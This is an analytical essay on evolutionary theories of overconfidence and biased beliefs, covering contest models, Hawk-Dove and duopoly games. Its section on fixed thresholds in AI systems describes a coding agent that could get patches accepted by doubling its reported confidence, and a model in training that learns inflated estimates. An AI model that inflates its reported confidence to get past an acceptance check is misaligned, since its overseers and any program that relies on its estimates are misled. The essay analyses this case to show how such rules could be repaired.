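### Could evolution have done better?

Johnson, Blumstein, Haselton and colleagues accept in *The evolution of error* (2013) that an agent with accurate estimates could avoid the more harmful errors by acting cautiously. People can look carefully before crossing a road without believing that a car is coming. But the researchers argue that brains often cannot keep track of all the probabilities and consequences involved, so natural selection may have favoured biased beliefs as a second-best solution. Such beliefs might have taken less energy to produce,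 allowed faster responses, or been easier to evolve because the brain already had most of what they required.

Their remaining reason is that selection favours changes that help immediately, so it can't reach a better design through a stage that leaves animals worse off. Suppose an animal needed two changes to its brain to weigh its risks properly, and either change alone would do harm. Selection would not produce the pair one step at a time. If a little extra confidence helped immediately, selection could favour that instead, and the population might never reach the better design.

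In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) consider some researchers' suggestion that belief in gods who punish wrongdoers evolved because it stopped people from cheating when being caught would have harmed them more than cheating helped them. Accurate beliefs about the risk of being caught, combined with some caution, would have been a simpler solution. But if people already tended to attribute events to unseen minds, selection could have built on that tendency instead of producing something new. McKay and Dennett find no strong evidence that this happened.

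McKay and Dennett also set a demanding test for adaptive false beliefs. Such a belief must have been regularly useful in the evolutionary past, useful in itself, and more than a cautious way of acting. Of the candidates they examine, they think only positive illusions pass, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities and prospects. In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, their reply to commentators, they report that some found no convincing evidence even for these, while others thought useful false beliefs so common as to be unsurprising.

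The constraints that Johnson and colleagues list are plausible and meet McKay and Efferson's objection in principle, but listing them does not show that any actually operated. Johnson and colleagues also argue that because two errors almost never have exactly equal costs, biases should be the norm throughout the animal world. Unequal costs do make biased behaviour the norm, but a biased belief still needs a constraint to explain it. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, suggest that a proper theory would have to explain how such constraints evolved. McKay and Efferson note that appealing to constraints is especially awkward for evolutionary psychologists, many of whom think the mind consists of separate, specialised systems. If it does, selection could improve each system without making the others worse, which would remove one obvious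 source of constraint.

### Evidence from people

An experiment can detect a cognitive bias only if accurate and biased beliefs would lead to different choices. McKay and Efferson discuss a study by Wilke and Barrett in which people guessed whether the next item in a sequence would be a hit or a miss. The participants tended to expect streaks, though the sequence was as random as coin tosses. But every way of guessing coin tosses is equally good, so someone who knew the sequence was random could also have guessed in streaks. A better test would tell people that the sequence contained exactly 50 hits and 50 misses. If the first two items were hits, the chance of another would be 48 in 98, and betting on a streak would be a mistake.

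The evidence on how men judge women's sexual interest is somewhat stronger. Haselton and Buss predicted that men would overestimate it, because a missed chance to have children would have been worse for them than a rejection. When men and women watched the same conversations, the men saw more sexual interest in the women than the female observers did. Both groups had the same evidence, so it seems they could not both be right. McKay and Efferson add that the groups may have had different past experience, which could justify different estimates, although they cite evidence against this explanation.

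Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tried to separate the effect of the stakes from that of a biased belief. In their experiment, 670 people in Zurich guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. The state had a one-third chance of being red. Before guessing, each person saw a private signal that was correct 60% of the time. In one version, a right answer gained 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3. In the other, the amounts rose to 6 francs when the state was red, so missing red cost twice as much as missing blue.

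People with accurate beliefs would guess very differently in the two versions. A red signal raises the chance of red from 33% to 43%, and a blue signal lowers it to 25%. With equal stakes, the threshold for guessing red is 50%, so a person with only their own signal should always guess blue. With unequal stakes, the threshold drops to 33%, so the person should follow the signal and guess red about 47% of the time. Participants guessed red 16.9% of the time with equal stakes and 58.8% with unequal ones. They chose red more often than predicted in both versions, but the increase between versions was close to the predicted one, so it can be explained without assuming that anyone misjudged the odds.

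The experimenters also tried to trigger a hypothesised bias towards seeing hidden agents behind events, which people may have evolved because overlooking an enemy was so dangerous. For some participants, the instructions therefore described the payments in the red state as rewards and punishments that "we" gave, instead of as income that rose or fell. This had no detectable effect on their guesses. People may have no such bias, or the change in wording may have been too weak to trigger it.

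A mathematical model in the same paper gives another reason biases may be hard to detect. In the model, people misread some of their evidence as favouring one state. A strong bias can keep moving their beliefs away from the truth. With a weaker bias, their beliefs usually move toward the truth as evidence comes in, but never reach it.

People in groups may also need to be careful about favouring the less harmful mistake. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* (2022) used simulated evolution to study groups whose members can watch one another decide. It found that members of large groups should avoid strong initial biases, because these often start false cascades, in which people copy the mistaken choices of those who acted earlier.

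Jefferson (2017), in *Born to be biased?*, questions whether the theory fits human optimism. An animal that sees a snake moves away, so researchers can compare the consequences of moving and staying. But a person who thinks she is less likely than average to be mugged may avoid dangerous streets or do nothing to reduce the risk. Researchers can't say whether her optimism steers her toward the less harmful mistake unless they know what it leads her to do.

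Where there is evidence, it is mixed. During an influenza outbreak at a college, unrealistically optimistic students were less inclined to take precautions such as washing their hands. Haselton and Nettle would expect the opposite, since they think people are optimistic about how well their own precautions work. But a study of men with HIV linked optimism about AIDS to healthier behaviour. Optimism can also increase the losses from failure. Someone who overestimates the prospects of a new business may start with a small investment and then keep adding time and money.

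Jefferson's other main doubt is whether people are more optimistic when success would bring large benefits and failure would do little harm, as the theory predicts. Researchers have instead found that people become less optimistic when they have more information or expect to have to justify their predictions, and more optimistic when they can easily picture the type of person who suffers a misfortune and see that they are not like that. The predicted effect could exist alongside these, but Jefferson finds no compelling evidence for it.

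Haselton and Nettle also allow that people can work out for themselves where optimism will benefit them, whether in hunting, at college or in their standing in the community. This helps the theory explain optimism about things that didn't exist in the evolutionary past. It also weakens the argument from constraints, because a person who can tell where success is valuable and failure does little harm already knows much of what she needs to set a sensible threshold.

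### Fixed thresholds in AI systems

An AI agent is in the same position as the agent with the 50% threshold whenever another component compares its confidence with a fixed number. Suppose a company's software accepts a coding agent's patch only if the agent reports at least a 50% chance that it works, whether the patch is for a test server or the payments system. If most patches have a 30% chance of a large benefit and do little harm if they fail, the company will lose useful work when the agent reports its chances accurately.

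The agent could get these patches accepted by doubling its estimates, but it wouldn't have to believe the higher numbers, because the acceptance rule depends only on the confidence it reports. A fixed rule of this kind therefore gives the agent at most a reason to exaggerate, not a reason to be wrong about its own abilities.

The company would do better to change the rule. Lowering the cut-off to 25% would admit exactly the same patches as doubling every report, and the reports would stay accurate for anyone else who used them. Suppose a planning program also uses the agent's confidence to choose between the long shot and a safer task that is sure to gain 1. The long shot has an expected gain of only 0.5, but if the agent reports 60%, the program will calculate 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2 and wrongly choose the long shot.

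A lower cut-off would still let through the bad bets. To keep them out, the company needs a rule that takes the stakes into account and requires a 20% chance for the long shot and 80% for the bad bet. If it can't alter the rule, perhaps because it bought the software from a supplier, it can convert the agent's probability into a separate score before passing it on:

score = pB / (pB + (1 − p)C)

The score is above 50% exactly when the patch is worth accepting. It is 63% for the long shot and 17% for the bad bet. Kurzban's mouse would have to make the same kind of adjustment, except that the agent keeps its true estimate. The company should not label the score a probability of success, or somebody will eventually use it as one.

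All these repairs require somebody to know roughly what is at stake. If the company doesn't know, neither an accurate agent nor an overconfident one can tell it which patches to accept. Inflated confidence would be a reasonable temporary fix only if nobody could change the rule or convert the numbers, nearly all the tasks were long shots, and no other person or program relied on the agent's estimates.

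The constraints that Johnson and colleagues describe therefore apply less to software than to brains. Calculating a threshold takes a computer almost no time or energy, and engineers can replace a bad rule without first going through worse ones. The fixed threshold is more likely to be in the software around the most capable models than in the models themselves, since the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's experiments adjusted their choices to the stakes.

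Training is more like natural selection, because it usually changes a model in many small steps according to how well it scores. If a model's training tasks are all long shots, it could learn to accept them either by overestimating its chances or by requiring a lower chance of success. Both would earn the same score, so its developers would have to change the stakes to find out which it had learned. If they offered it the bad bet and told it what it could gain or lose, a model with accurate beliefs that weighs the stakes would decline, while one that had learned to double its estimates would estimate its chance at 90% and accept.

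## The case that overconfidence wins contests

The best-known argument that evolution favours overconfidence comes from a model of contests that the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published in 2011. Earlier writers had suggested that overconfident people succeed because they are more ambitious, give up less easily or bluff more convincingly. Johnson and Fowler's model includes none of these effects. An agent that overestimates its strength does not become any stronger, and its rival cannot see what it believes. Overconfidence only leads the agent to claim more prizes, but it can still spread until every agent is overconfident.

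### The rules of the contest

Two agents come across a prize worth r, such as food or territory, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one claims it, that agent takes the prize. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c in the fight, and the stronger one takes the prize. If neither claims it, nobody gets anything.

Let a be the agent's own strength minus its rival's, so that the agent would win a fight if a is above zero. It cannot observe this gap exactly, because it misjudges its rival's strength by an amount e, upward or downward with equal chance. It may also misjudge itself. It adds a self-bias k to its true strength, where k is positive for an overconfident agent, negative for an underconfident one and zero for an unbiased one. It claims the prize if it seems to be the stronger of the two, which means that

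a + k ± e > 0

Suppose the rival's strength is 50 and the error e is 5, so the agent sees the rival as either 45 or 55. An unbiased agent with a strength of 53 claims the prize only when it sees 45. An overconfident agent with the same strength and a self-bias of 5 believes its strength is 58 and claims either way. This helps, because it would win a fight. If the agent's strength is instead 43, the unbiased agent never claims. The overconfident one believes its strength is 48, claims when it sees the rival as 45, and loses if the rival claims too.

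The same working for every gap gives how often each type of agent claims:

| True gap a | Underconfident (k = −e) | Unbiased (k = 0) | Overconfident (k = e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2e | Always | Always | Always |
| e to 2e | Half the time | Always | Always |
| 0 to e | Half the time | Half the time | Always |
| −e to 0 | Never | Half the time | Half the time |
| −2e to −e | Never | Never | Half the time |
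| Below −2e | Never | Never | Never |

The overconfident agent behaves differently from the unbiased one only when it is slightly stronger than its rival (a gap of 0 to e) or moderately weaker (−2e to −e). Overconfidence helps overall if the agent gains more in the first case than it loses in the second.

### When overconfidence pays

Suppose that everyone else is already overconfident, with k = e, and compare an agent like them with an unbiased one.

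When a lies between 0 and e, the overconfident agent always claims and the unbiased agent claims half the time. The rival is weaker, but it is overconfident too, so it claims half the time. Each extra claim therefore brings in the prize and leads to a fight half the time, which makes it worth r − c/2. Since overconfidence adds a claim in half of these contests, it gains

(r − c/2) / 2

When a lies between −2e and −e, the overconfident agent claims half the time and the unbiased agent never does. The rival is stronger and always claims, so the overconfident agent loses a fight whenever it claims, and its average loss is c/2.

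If e is small, the two ranges of gaps are about equally common, and overconfidence comes out ahead when

(r − c/2) / 2 − c/2 > 0, or r > 1.5c

If a fight costs each side 4 and the prize is worth 8, overconfidence gains 3 in close contests and loses 2 in the others. If the prize is worth only 5, it gains 1.5 in close contests and still loses 2 in the others. When errors are larger, the threshold ratio of prize to cost falls somewhat below 1.5 if evenly matched rivals meet more often than mismatched ones, because overconfidence then helps in more contests than it hurts.

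Johnson and Fowler find that when r/c exceeds 3/2, the only evolutionarily stable population has k = e, a bias exactly as large as the error in judging rivals. No rarer type can displace this population. In the model, overconfidence increases as rivals become harder to judge, and agents that could see each other's strength perfectly would gain nothing from it.

In *The evolution of error*, Johnson and colleagues suggest that biases could escalate when several agents each adjust to the others' errors. They are thinking of courtship, where men's overestimates of women's interest should lead women to discount men's advances more heavily, which would push the men to overestimate even more. In the contest model, however, the escalation stops at k = e. An agent with a larger bias would claim some prizes that an agent with k = e leaves alone, but in all of those cases it is weaker than its rival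 and the rival is certain to claim too, so it would only add fights that it loses.

### When the prize is smaller

When r is less than 1.5c, Johnson and Fowler find mixed and underconfident populations, because an agent surrounded by overconfident rivals does best to be underconfident, with k = −e, and leave the doubtful contests to them.

Among underconfident rivals, who never claim when they are the weaker side, boldness pays again. Compare an overconfident agent with an underconfident one in that setting. When the agent is stronger by less than 2e, overconfidence adds a claim half the time, and each added claim is worth the full r because nobody opposes it. When the agent is weaker by less than 2e, overconfidence again adds a claim half the time. The stronger rival contests half of these, so each is worth (r − c)/2. The total is

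r/2 + (r − c)/4

This is positive when r is greater than c/3. If r is between c/3 and 1.5c, each type does well when the other is common, so the two can coexist. If r is below c/3, underconfidence does better whichever type is common.

An unbiased population can also resist both types in this middle range if errors are small, which fits Johnson and Fowler's conclusion that unbiased agents are stable only under limited conditions. Overconfidence is therefore not always an advantage in their model, which favours underconfidence when an agent has much more to lose from a fight than to gain from the prize.

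### Normal errors, a third contestant and Hawk-Dove

Because an error of exactly plus or minus e is artificial, Johnson and Fowler also tried errors that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, in which small misjudgments are more common than large ones. In that version, Johnson and colleagues report, overconfidence evolves once r/c exceeds about 0.7, so it can help even when the prize is worth less than the cost of fighting for it.

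The reason is that many claims meet no opposition. In the extreme case where errors are so large that the agents can hardly tell who is stronger, each unbiased agent claims half the time. An extra claim is then worth r − c/2 to the stronger agent and r/2 − c/2 to the weaker one, which gets the prize only when its rival holds back. The average of these two values is positive when r is more than two thirds of c. If errors are normally distributed and very small compared with the usual gaps in strength, a little overconfidence starts to help at r = 0.8c. A threshold of r/c near 0.7 lies between these two thresholds.

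*Evolution* (van Veelen and Nowak, 2011), a commentary that *Nature* published alongside the model, points out that the conditions favouring overconfidence cover much of the range the model allows, and that both overconfidence and conflict tend to increase as resources become more plentiful. This makes the result more robust mathematically, but we don't know how often real contests met those conditions, because nobody has measured r and c for the fights that shaped human evolution.

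Johnson and Fowler also extended the model to three contestants, and overconfidence can evolve there too. A third rival makes unbiased agents more reluctant to claim, which can make bold claims more worthwhile. Suppose that agents claim only if they seem stronger than both others and, as before, can hardly tell who is stronger. Each unbiased agent then claims a quarter of the time. If every claimant loses c when there is a fight, an extra claim wins the prize 77% of the time and leads to a fight 44% of the time. It is worth making when r is above 0.57c, compared with 0.67c for two contestants.

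The contest is closely related to Hawk-Dove, biology's standard game for fights over resources, in which each of two animals either fights for the prize (hawk) or gives way (dove). A hawk takes the prize from a dove, and two doves settle the matter by chance. When two hawks fight, the loser is harmed. If that harm is greater than the value of the prize, neither an all-hawk nor an all-dove population can last, because a lone dove would do better than the hawks by avoiding fights, and a lone hawk would take every prize it contested with the doves.

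Claiming corresponds to playing hawk in the hawk-dove game. Unlike the players in that game, Johnson and Fowler's agents have some idea of who would win, and neither gets the prize if both hold back. When an agent can't tell who is stronger, it always plays hawk if it is overconfident and dove if it is underconfident. The mixed populations at lower values of r/c therefore arise for much the same reason as the mixture of hawks and doves. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) later placed a similar contest on a social network and let agents evolve bluffing as well.

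### What the unbiased agent ignores

James Marshall, Pete Trimmer, Alasdair Houston and John McNamara published a critique of the model in *Trends in Ecology and Evolution* in August 2013. They mainly object that Johnson and Fowler's agents ignore how much they stand to gain or lose. An agent claims the prize if it seems stronger, whether the prize is a scrap of food or a territory that could feed it for life. Overconfidence then wins because it makes up for this defect in the rule.

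Let s be the gap in strength that an agent observes when it judges itself correctly, so that s is the true gap plus or minus e. Johnson and Fowler's agent claims when s + k is above zero, which is the same as

s > −k

The self-bias k therefore only moves the cut-off on the observed gap. An agent that judged its own strength accurately would make exactly the same claims if it used the same cut-off.

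Such an agent would also have good reason to choose that cut-off. Suppose it observes a gap between −e and e. The true gap is either s + e, in which case it is stronger, or s − e, in which case it is weaker. When e is small, both are about equally likely, so a calibrated agent gives itself a 50% chance of being stronger. If its rivals are overconfident, a claim is worth r − c/2 when it is stronger and −c when it is weaker. With a probability p of being stronger, it should claim when

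p(r − c/2) − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (r + c/2)

This threshold is 40% when the prize is worth twice the cost of a fight, so the agent claims, and 67% when the prize and the cost are equal, so it holds back. The threshold is 50% when the prize is worth 1.5 times the cost, which is Johnson and Fowler's condition for overconfidence to take over.

When the observed gap s is outside this range, the agent knows who is stronger, so it claims if s is above e and holds back if s is below −e. So when r exceeds 1.5c, it claims whenever s is above −e. An agent with a self-bias of e does the same, so its overconfidence gives it no advantage.

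The agent that Johnson and Fowler count as unbiased is therefore a weak opponent. It judges its own strength correctly but takes its view of the rival at face value. Even when the gap it observes is small, it treats whichever side looks stronger as the stronger one, though its true chance of being stronger is 50%. Like the agents in the discussion of unequal costs, it acts only if it thinks it is more likely than not to win, whatever is at stake.

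Marshall and colleagues distinguish cognitive biases, which they accept can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are systematic departures from the best course of action. When r exceeds 1.5c, the overconfident agent has a cognitive bias but no outcome bias. The agent without a cognitive bias has an outcome bias, because it gives up contests that are worth entering. Johnson and Fowler compare these two agents but leave out an agent with neither bias.

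The critics also point out that such theories would be hard to test on animals, because an animal's beliefs are private and its actions alone don't reveal them. An animal that claims a prize might be overrating the prize rather than its own strength. *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* describes a computer simulation in which animals could misjudge the value of food depending on how hungry they were. Selection favoured those that overestimated it, either when hungry or all the time, and never those that underestimated it. The researchers accept that the bias may have succeeded simply because it led animals into more contests. They reply that any model of fighting needs some variable that determines whether an animal fights, and the estimated value of food is one.

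The same increase in fighting can come from overestimating one's strength, overestimating the value of the prize, or judging both accurately and using a suitable cut-off for when to fight. Under Johnson and Fowler's payoffs, selection does not favor any one of these over the others.

### The defence from simplicity

Johnson and Fowler reply that natural selection has to work with simple rules. An animal that compares its strength with its rival's and slightly overestimates its own doesn't need to work out the value of the prize, the harm from a fight or the chance that its rival will claim the prize. Natural selection can account for these factors over many generations by adjusting the size of the bias.

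Johnson, Fowler and their colleagues agree with the critics that the model produces the same behaviour as a rational actor with full information who adds a particular "risk premium", an allowance for risk, to every decision. They see two advantages in describing this behaviour as overconfidence. Biased agents can make equally good decisions with much less information, and the model explains where a taste for risk comes from, which economists usually take as given.

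The critics reply that an agent can judge itself accurately and still use what it knows about the prize and the danger. That information is valuable, and being unbiased doesn't require ignoring it. The defence works only if animals can't use this information.

There is a good deal of evidence, some of it in Johnson and colleagues' own paper, that animals have at least a rough sense of what is at stake. Small birds take more risks when feeding as evening approaches, because they need enough energy to survive the night. Animals fight more over resources when crowding has left them short of food. They also adjust their risk-taking to their age, strength and hunger.

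A fixed bias would also serve such an animal badly when prizes vary. Suppose each side loses c = 4 in a fight, and half the prizes are worth r = 8 and half are worth r = 4. Among overconfident rivals, an agent that can't tell who is stronger gains (r − 1.5c)/2 on average by claiming, which is 1 for the larger prize and −1 for the smaller. An agent that is always overconfident claims both and breaks even. An accurate agent that weighs the stakes claims only the larger prize and gains 0.5 per doubtful contest on average. The overconfident agent could match it only by adjusting its self-bias to each prize, which would take the same information, as with Kurzban's mouse.

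If prizes and fights hardly varied, an animal could rely on a fixed rule, such as "claim the prize unless the rival looks clearly stronger", and still judge its own strength correctly. The animal would need less information because the cut-off is fixed, and overconfidence would not reduce that need any further.

The argument would work if brains could shift their view of themselves more easily than they can shift the point at which they act. Perhaps the comparison "am I stronger?" evolved early, and selection could change only its inputs. But as with the other proposed constraints on brains, researchers would have to show that this one exists.

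Johnson and colleagues find it significant that the model produced similar conditions for overconfidence without assuming anything about error management: uncertainty, and a prize that is large compared with what an agent loses by competing. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because in both theories an agent does better by acting on long odds when the possible gain is large relative to the possible loss, and an accurate agent would do that too.

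The contest model is therefore good evidence that selection can favour bold behaviour, and poor evidence that it favours false beliefs.

### A contest in which accurate weighing is not enough

Two of the critics later described a contest in which an animal that responds to its real payoffs still loses out. McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021), in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, simulated a population of 15,000 animals that lived in small groups and played many rounds of Hawk-Dove. The prize was worth 2, and the loser of a fight lost 4. The animals did not recognise one another. Each tracked what it had earned from playing hawk and from playing dove, and usually chose whichever had earned more, but occasionally tried the other.

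In groups of ten, about half the animals came to play hawk most of the time and half came to play dove. Every animal was doing the best it could given what the others did, but the hawks earned more. With five of each, a hawk meets four other hawks and five doves. It loses 1 on average against a hawk and gains 2 from a dove, so it averages 0.67 per round. A dove gets nothing from the five hawks and an average of 1 from each of the four other doves, so it averages 0.44. A dove that switched to hawk would meet five hawks and four doves and average 0.33, which is less than it earns as a dove.

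The researchers then let some animals experience prizes as more rewarding than they were. An animal with this bias played hawk more often. Playing hawk then brought the others in its group less reward, so they learned to play dove, which left more prizes for the biased animal. It often played hawk in rounds where dove would have been better, but it gained more from the change in the others' behaviour than it lost in those rounds. In a simulation of evolution, the bias spread quickly and settled at a stable level, which was substantial in small groups.

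This is a better argument for bias than Johnson and Fowler's, because the unbiased animals take the stakes into account. But it supports overvaluing the prize rather than overconfidence, and an animal that knew its rivals would learn to give way could play hawk just as stubbornly without any bias. It also depends on rivals adjusting to a particular animal's boldness, which the agents in Johnson and Fowler's contest don't do.

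### What overconfidence does to the group

An agent can gain from a trait that leaves everyone worse off once it has spread. In Hawk-Dove, a group of ten doves would average a payoff of 1 per round, more than either the hawks or the doves earn in the mixed group. Johnson and Fowler's contest has a similar problem, and its payoffs allow an exact calculation.

The comparison between unbiased and overconfident pairs covers agents whose strengths differ by less than 2e, with all gaps in that range treated as equally common. Larger gaps don't affect the comparison, because the stronger agent claims and the weaker one holds back in either case.

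When both agents are overconfident, the stronger one always claims and the weaker one claims half the time. The prize never goes to waste, but half the contests end in a fight, which costs the pair 2c. Together they get

r − c

When both are unbiased and the gap is between e and 2e, the stronger agent takes the prize unopposed and the pair gets r. When the gap is below e, each claims half the time. A quarter of these contests end with nobody claiming and another quarter end in a fight, so the pair gets 0.75r − 0.5c on average. Over the whole range, that comes to

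0.875r − 0.25c

Unbiased pairs waste the prize in one contest in eight and fight in another one in eight. Overconfidence recovers the wasted prizes, which adds r/8, but it raises the share of contests that end in a fight to one half, which subtracts 0.75c. The pair therefore gains overall only if r is above 6c.

Selection starts to favour overconfidence at 1.5c. Between r = 1.5c and r = 6c, it therefore favours a trait that leaves the group worse off. The table gives the average total for a pair when a fight costs each side 4:

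| Prize | Underconfident pair | Unbiased pair | Overconfident pair | Type that selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.125 | −3 | Underconfident |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 | Overconfident |
| 32 | 16 | 27 | 28 | Overconfident |

Underconfident pairs never fight, but they leave half the prizes unclaimed. Underconfidence suits both the individual and the group when the prize is worth 1, but overconfidence suits both when the prize is worth 32, because an unclaimed prize is then much worse than a fight.

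At a prize of 8, the agents face a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each does better by making a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it. When all the agents are unbiased, each averages 3. If one becomes overconfident, its average rises to 3.25. When all are overconfident, each averages only 2, but an agent that goes back to being unbiased gets 1.75, so none gains by giving up overconfidence alone.

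Replacing the false beliefs with accurate ones wouldn't prevent the loss, because an accurate agent that weighs the stakes claims in the same contests as the overconfident one and gets into the same fights. The loss comes from the competition, and agents can avoid it only by changing the rules. For example, they could toss a coin for the prize, and the pair would then get the full r every time. The pair loses nothing if the weaker agent wins the toss, because in this model the prize is worth the same to either agent.

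In the simulations of war in *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011), overconfident states consistently came to predominate over unbiased and underconfident ones across a wide range of settings. The researchers think they may even have understated the advantage, since they left out the possibility that a state's confidence deters rivals, attracts allies or wins concessions. But predominance measures how states do against each other, not how well they do together, and a trait can raise a state's share of the total while the fighting makes the total smaller.

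Johnson and Fowler limit their finding to small-scale conflicts, according to Discover's *Overestimating Your Own Abilities May Be an Evolutionary Boost*, and compare overconfidence to the body's craving for calories, which was useful when modern humans evolved but can be harmful now. They don't recommend overconfidence to modern governments or banks. The calculation for pairs favours overconfidence more than one for a war or a financial crash would, because it counts only what the two contestants lose. When other people also lose from the fight, the prize has to be worth even more than 6c before overconfidence benefits everyone taken together.

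## The case that overconfidence pays by changing what others do

In Johnson and Fowler's contest, an accurate agent can match an overconfident one by using a suitable cut-off, because rivals never learn what either believes. If rivals do learn it, a cut-off may not be enough. Suppose everyone in town knows that a certain driver is convinced other cars will always stop for her. They let her through to avoid being hit. A driver with accurate beliefs could decide to be just as bold, but the others would expect her to brake once she saw that they weren't stopping, so they would have less reason to give way. The overconfident driver has what economists call a commitment, because others can see that she will not change course and have to take that into account.

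### A false belief that raises profits

Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, show how this works with a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Each company chooses how much to make without seeing the other's choice. Production costs nothing, and the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the two outputs. Company 1 therefore earns q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂), and its best response to an output of q₂ is

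q₁ = (1 − q₂) / 2

If both companies predict each other correctly, each makes 1/3 and earns 1/9.

Now suppose company 1 is convinced that its rival will produce nothing, and no evidence will change its mind. It produces 1/2. The rival knows this, so it produces only 1/4. Company 1 expected a price of 1/2 and a profit of 1/4. The actual price is 1/4 and its profit is 1/8, which is still more than the 1/9 it would have earned with an accurate belief.

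| Beliefs | Output of 1 | Output of 2 | Price | Profit of 1 | Profit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Company 1 expects its rival to make nothing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Each expects the other to make nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false belief raises a company's profit only if the other company responds by producing less. If both hold it, they produce so much that neither earns anything, so a company whose rival won't cut back does better to stay accurate and earn 1/16.

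Company 1 has swap regret here, because it could raise its profit from 0.125 to 9/64 (about 0.141) by cutting its output to 3/8 while its rival produces 1/4. But it could not keep that extra profit. If its rival expected the cut, the rival would produce 5/16, company 1 would want to cut back again, and the two would end up at 1/3 each.

Company 1 is wrong about its rival, but overrating its own efficiency would give it the same kind of advantage. Suppose each unit really costs 0.2 to make. Two accurate companies would each produce about 0.27 and earn 0.071. If company 1 wrongly believes its units cost nothing to make, and its rival knows it believes this, company 1 produces 0.4, the rival cuts back to 0.2, and company 1 earns 0.08.

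### Biased-belief equilibrium

Heller and Winter study which false beliefs could last by giving each player a rule that turns the rival's actual behaviour into the behaviour the player believes it sees. Company 1's rule turns every output into zero. Each player then chooses the best response to what it believes. The result is a biased-belief equilibrium if neither player could do better with a different rule, given that the other would respond to the change. In the main version of the theory, a player may misjudge the size of a change in the rival's behaviour but not its direction.

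A false belief can give a player a strategic advantage only if the player is committed to it, so that contrary evidence doesn't change its behaviour, and rivals respond to that behaviour. People might commit themselves to a belief by reading only newspapers they agree with, by following an ideology passionately, or by being naive or narcissistic.

A stubborn rival may not respond. Suppose company 2 always expects company 1 to make 1/3 and ignores any sign that it won't. Company 2 then makes 1/3 whatever company 1 does, and if company 1 makes 1/2, company 1 earns only 1/12. Two companies with correct but rigid expectations are therefore in equilibrium, while two that are accurate and alert to each other's beliefs are not, because either could gain by becoming biased.

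In some games, a false belief gains nothing even if rivals respond to it. Heller and Winter prove that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, biased beliefs leave the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They also prove that if either player has an action that is best whatever the other does, biased beliefs can't produce any outcome that accurate players couldn't have reached. For example, both players in a prisoner's dilemma still defect, even if each expects the other to cooperate.

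### When optimism pays and when pessimism does

In the duopoly, the more one company makes, the less the other wants to make. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes. Prices are usually strategic complements, because a seller can charge more when its competitor does. Heller and Winter find that wishful thinking, believing that the other player is acting more favourably than it is, can persist in both kinds of game. No other kind of bias can, except when a player is already at the limit of what it can do.

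When players' actions are strategic complements, wishful thinking can benefit both players. Suppose two shops are at opposite ends of a street, with customers spread evenly between them. A shop that charges s while the other charges t sells to (1 + t − s)/2 of the customers, so its best price is (1 + t)/2. If both shops predict each other's price correctly, each charges 1 and earns 1/2. If each wrongly believes that the other charges 3, each charges 2 and earns 1.

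Neither shop can gain by becoming accurate and undercutting the other, because in Heller and Winter's equilibrium each shop's belief changes with the other's price. When one shop charges any price t between 0.5 and 2, the other believes the price is 2t − 1, and its best response to that belief is to charge t. The biased shop therefore matches every cut. If one shop became accurate, prices would fall until both charged 1 and earned 1/2 again.

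These false beliefs help the shops at their customers' expense. Everyone in the model buys from one shop or the other, so all the extra profit comes from customers paying twice as much. Heller and Winter describe such outcomes as better for social welfare, but they count only the two sellers.

When the sellers' choices are substitutes, both sellers lose if both are wishful. If each company in the duopoly believes that the other produces 0.2 less than it really does, each produces 0.4 and earns 0.08 instead of 0.111. Customers gain, because the price falls from 0.33 to 0.2. Heller and Winter point to laboratory experiments in which people cooperated more when their choices were complements than when they were substitutes. Their theory predicts this, but the experiments don't establish that false beliefs caused it.

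Pessimism helps when one player responds to the other's extra effort by trying harder, while the other responds by trying less hard. This can happen in a contest between a favourite and an underdog, where the favourite is the one who tries harder. Suppose each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and the prize is worth 4 to the favourite and 1 to the underdog. If both have accurate beliefs, the favourite puts in 0.64 and the underdog 0.16. The underdog wins 20% of the time and gains 0.04 on average after subtracting its effort.

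If the underdog is convinced the favourite will put in 0.87, it puts in only about 0.06. The favourite can then put in only 0.44. The underdog wins just 12.5% of the time, but it saves so much effort that its average gain rises to about 0.06. The favourite gains as well. So an underconfident agent can also do better than an accurate one by changing what its rival does. Heller and Winter think games of this kind are less common, so they expect wishful thinking to be more common than pessimism.

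### What rivals need to notice

A rival can respond to an agent's overconfidence without knowing what the agent believes. In the evolutionary version of Heller and Winter's theory, agents only need to recognise that they are facing a different type of opponent and learn how that type behaves.

Opponents may sometimes fail to recognise overconfidence. Suppose company 2 is used to opponents with accurate beliefs and produces 1/3 unless it notices that company 1 expects it to produce nothing. Company 1 earns 1/8 when company 2 notices and 1/12 when it doesn't, so company 1's belief earns more on average than an accurate one only if company 2 notices more than two thirds of the time.

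A milder bias can pay at lower odds. If the rival notices a change in company 1's belief with probability p, Heller and Winter find an equilibrium in which company 1 stubbornly makes 1/(3 − p) and an accurate rival best responds. Company 1 then earns

(2 − p) / (2(3 − p)²)

With p = 1/2, company 1 believes its rival makes 0.2, but the rival really makes 0.3. Company 1 makes 0.4 and earns 0.12. It earns 0.125 when the rival always notices and 0.111 when the rival never does.

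The advantage disappears if nobody can ever tell which type they are facing. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, explain that accurate and biased agents then meet the same behaviour from others. An accurate agent that knows the game and chooses its best response to that behaviour can't earn less than a biased one.

### False beliefs that survive the evidence

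A company that expects its rival to make nothing sees the rival make 1/4 every time, so it would soon give up that belief if it learned from experience at all. An error lasts longer if it fits what the company sees.

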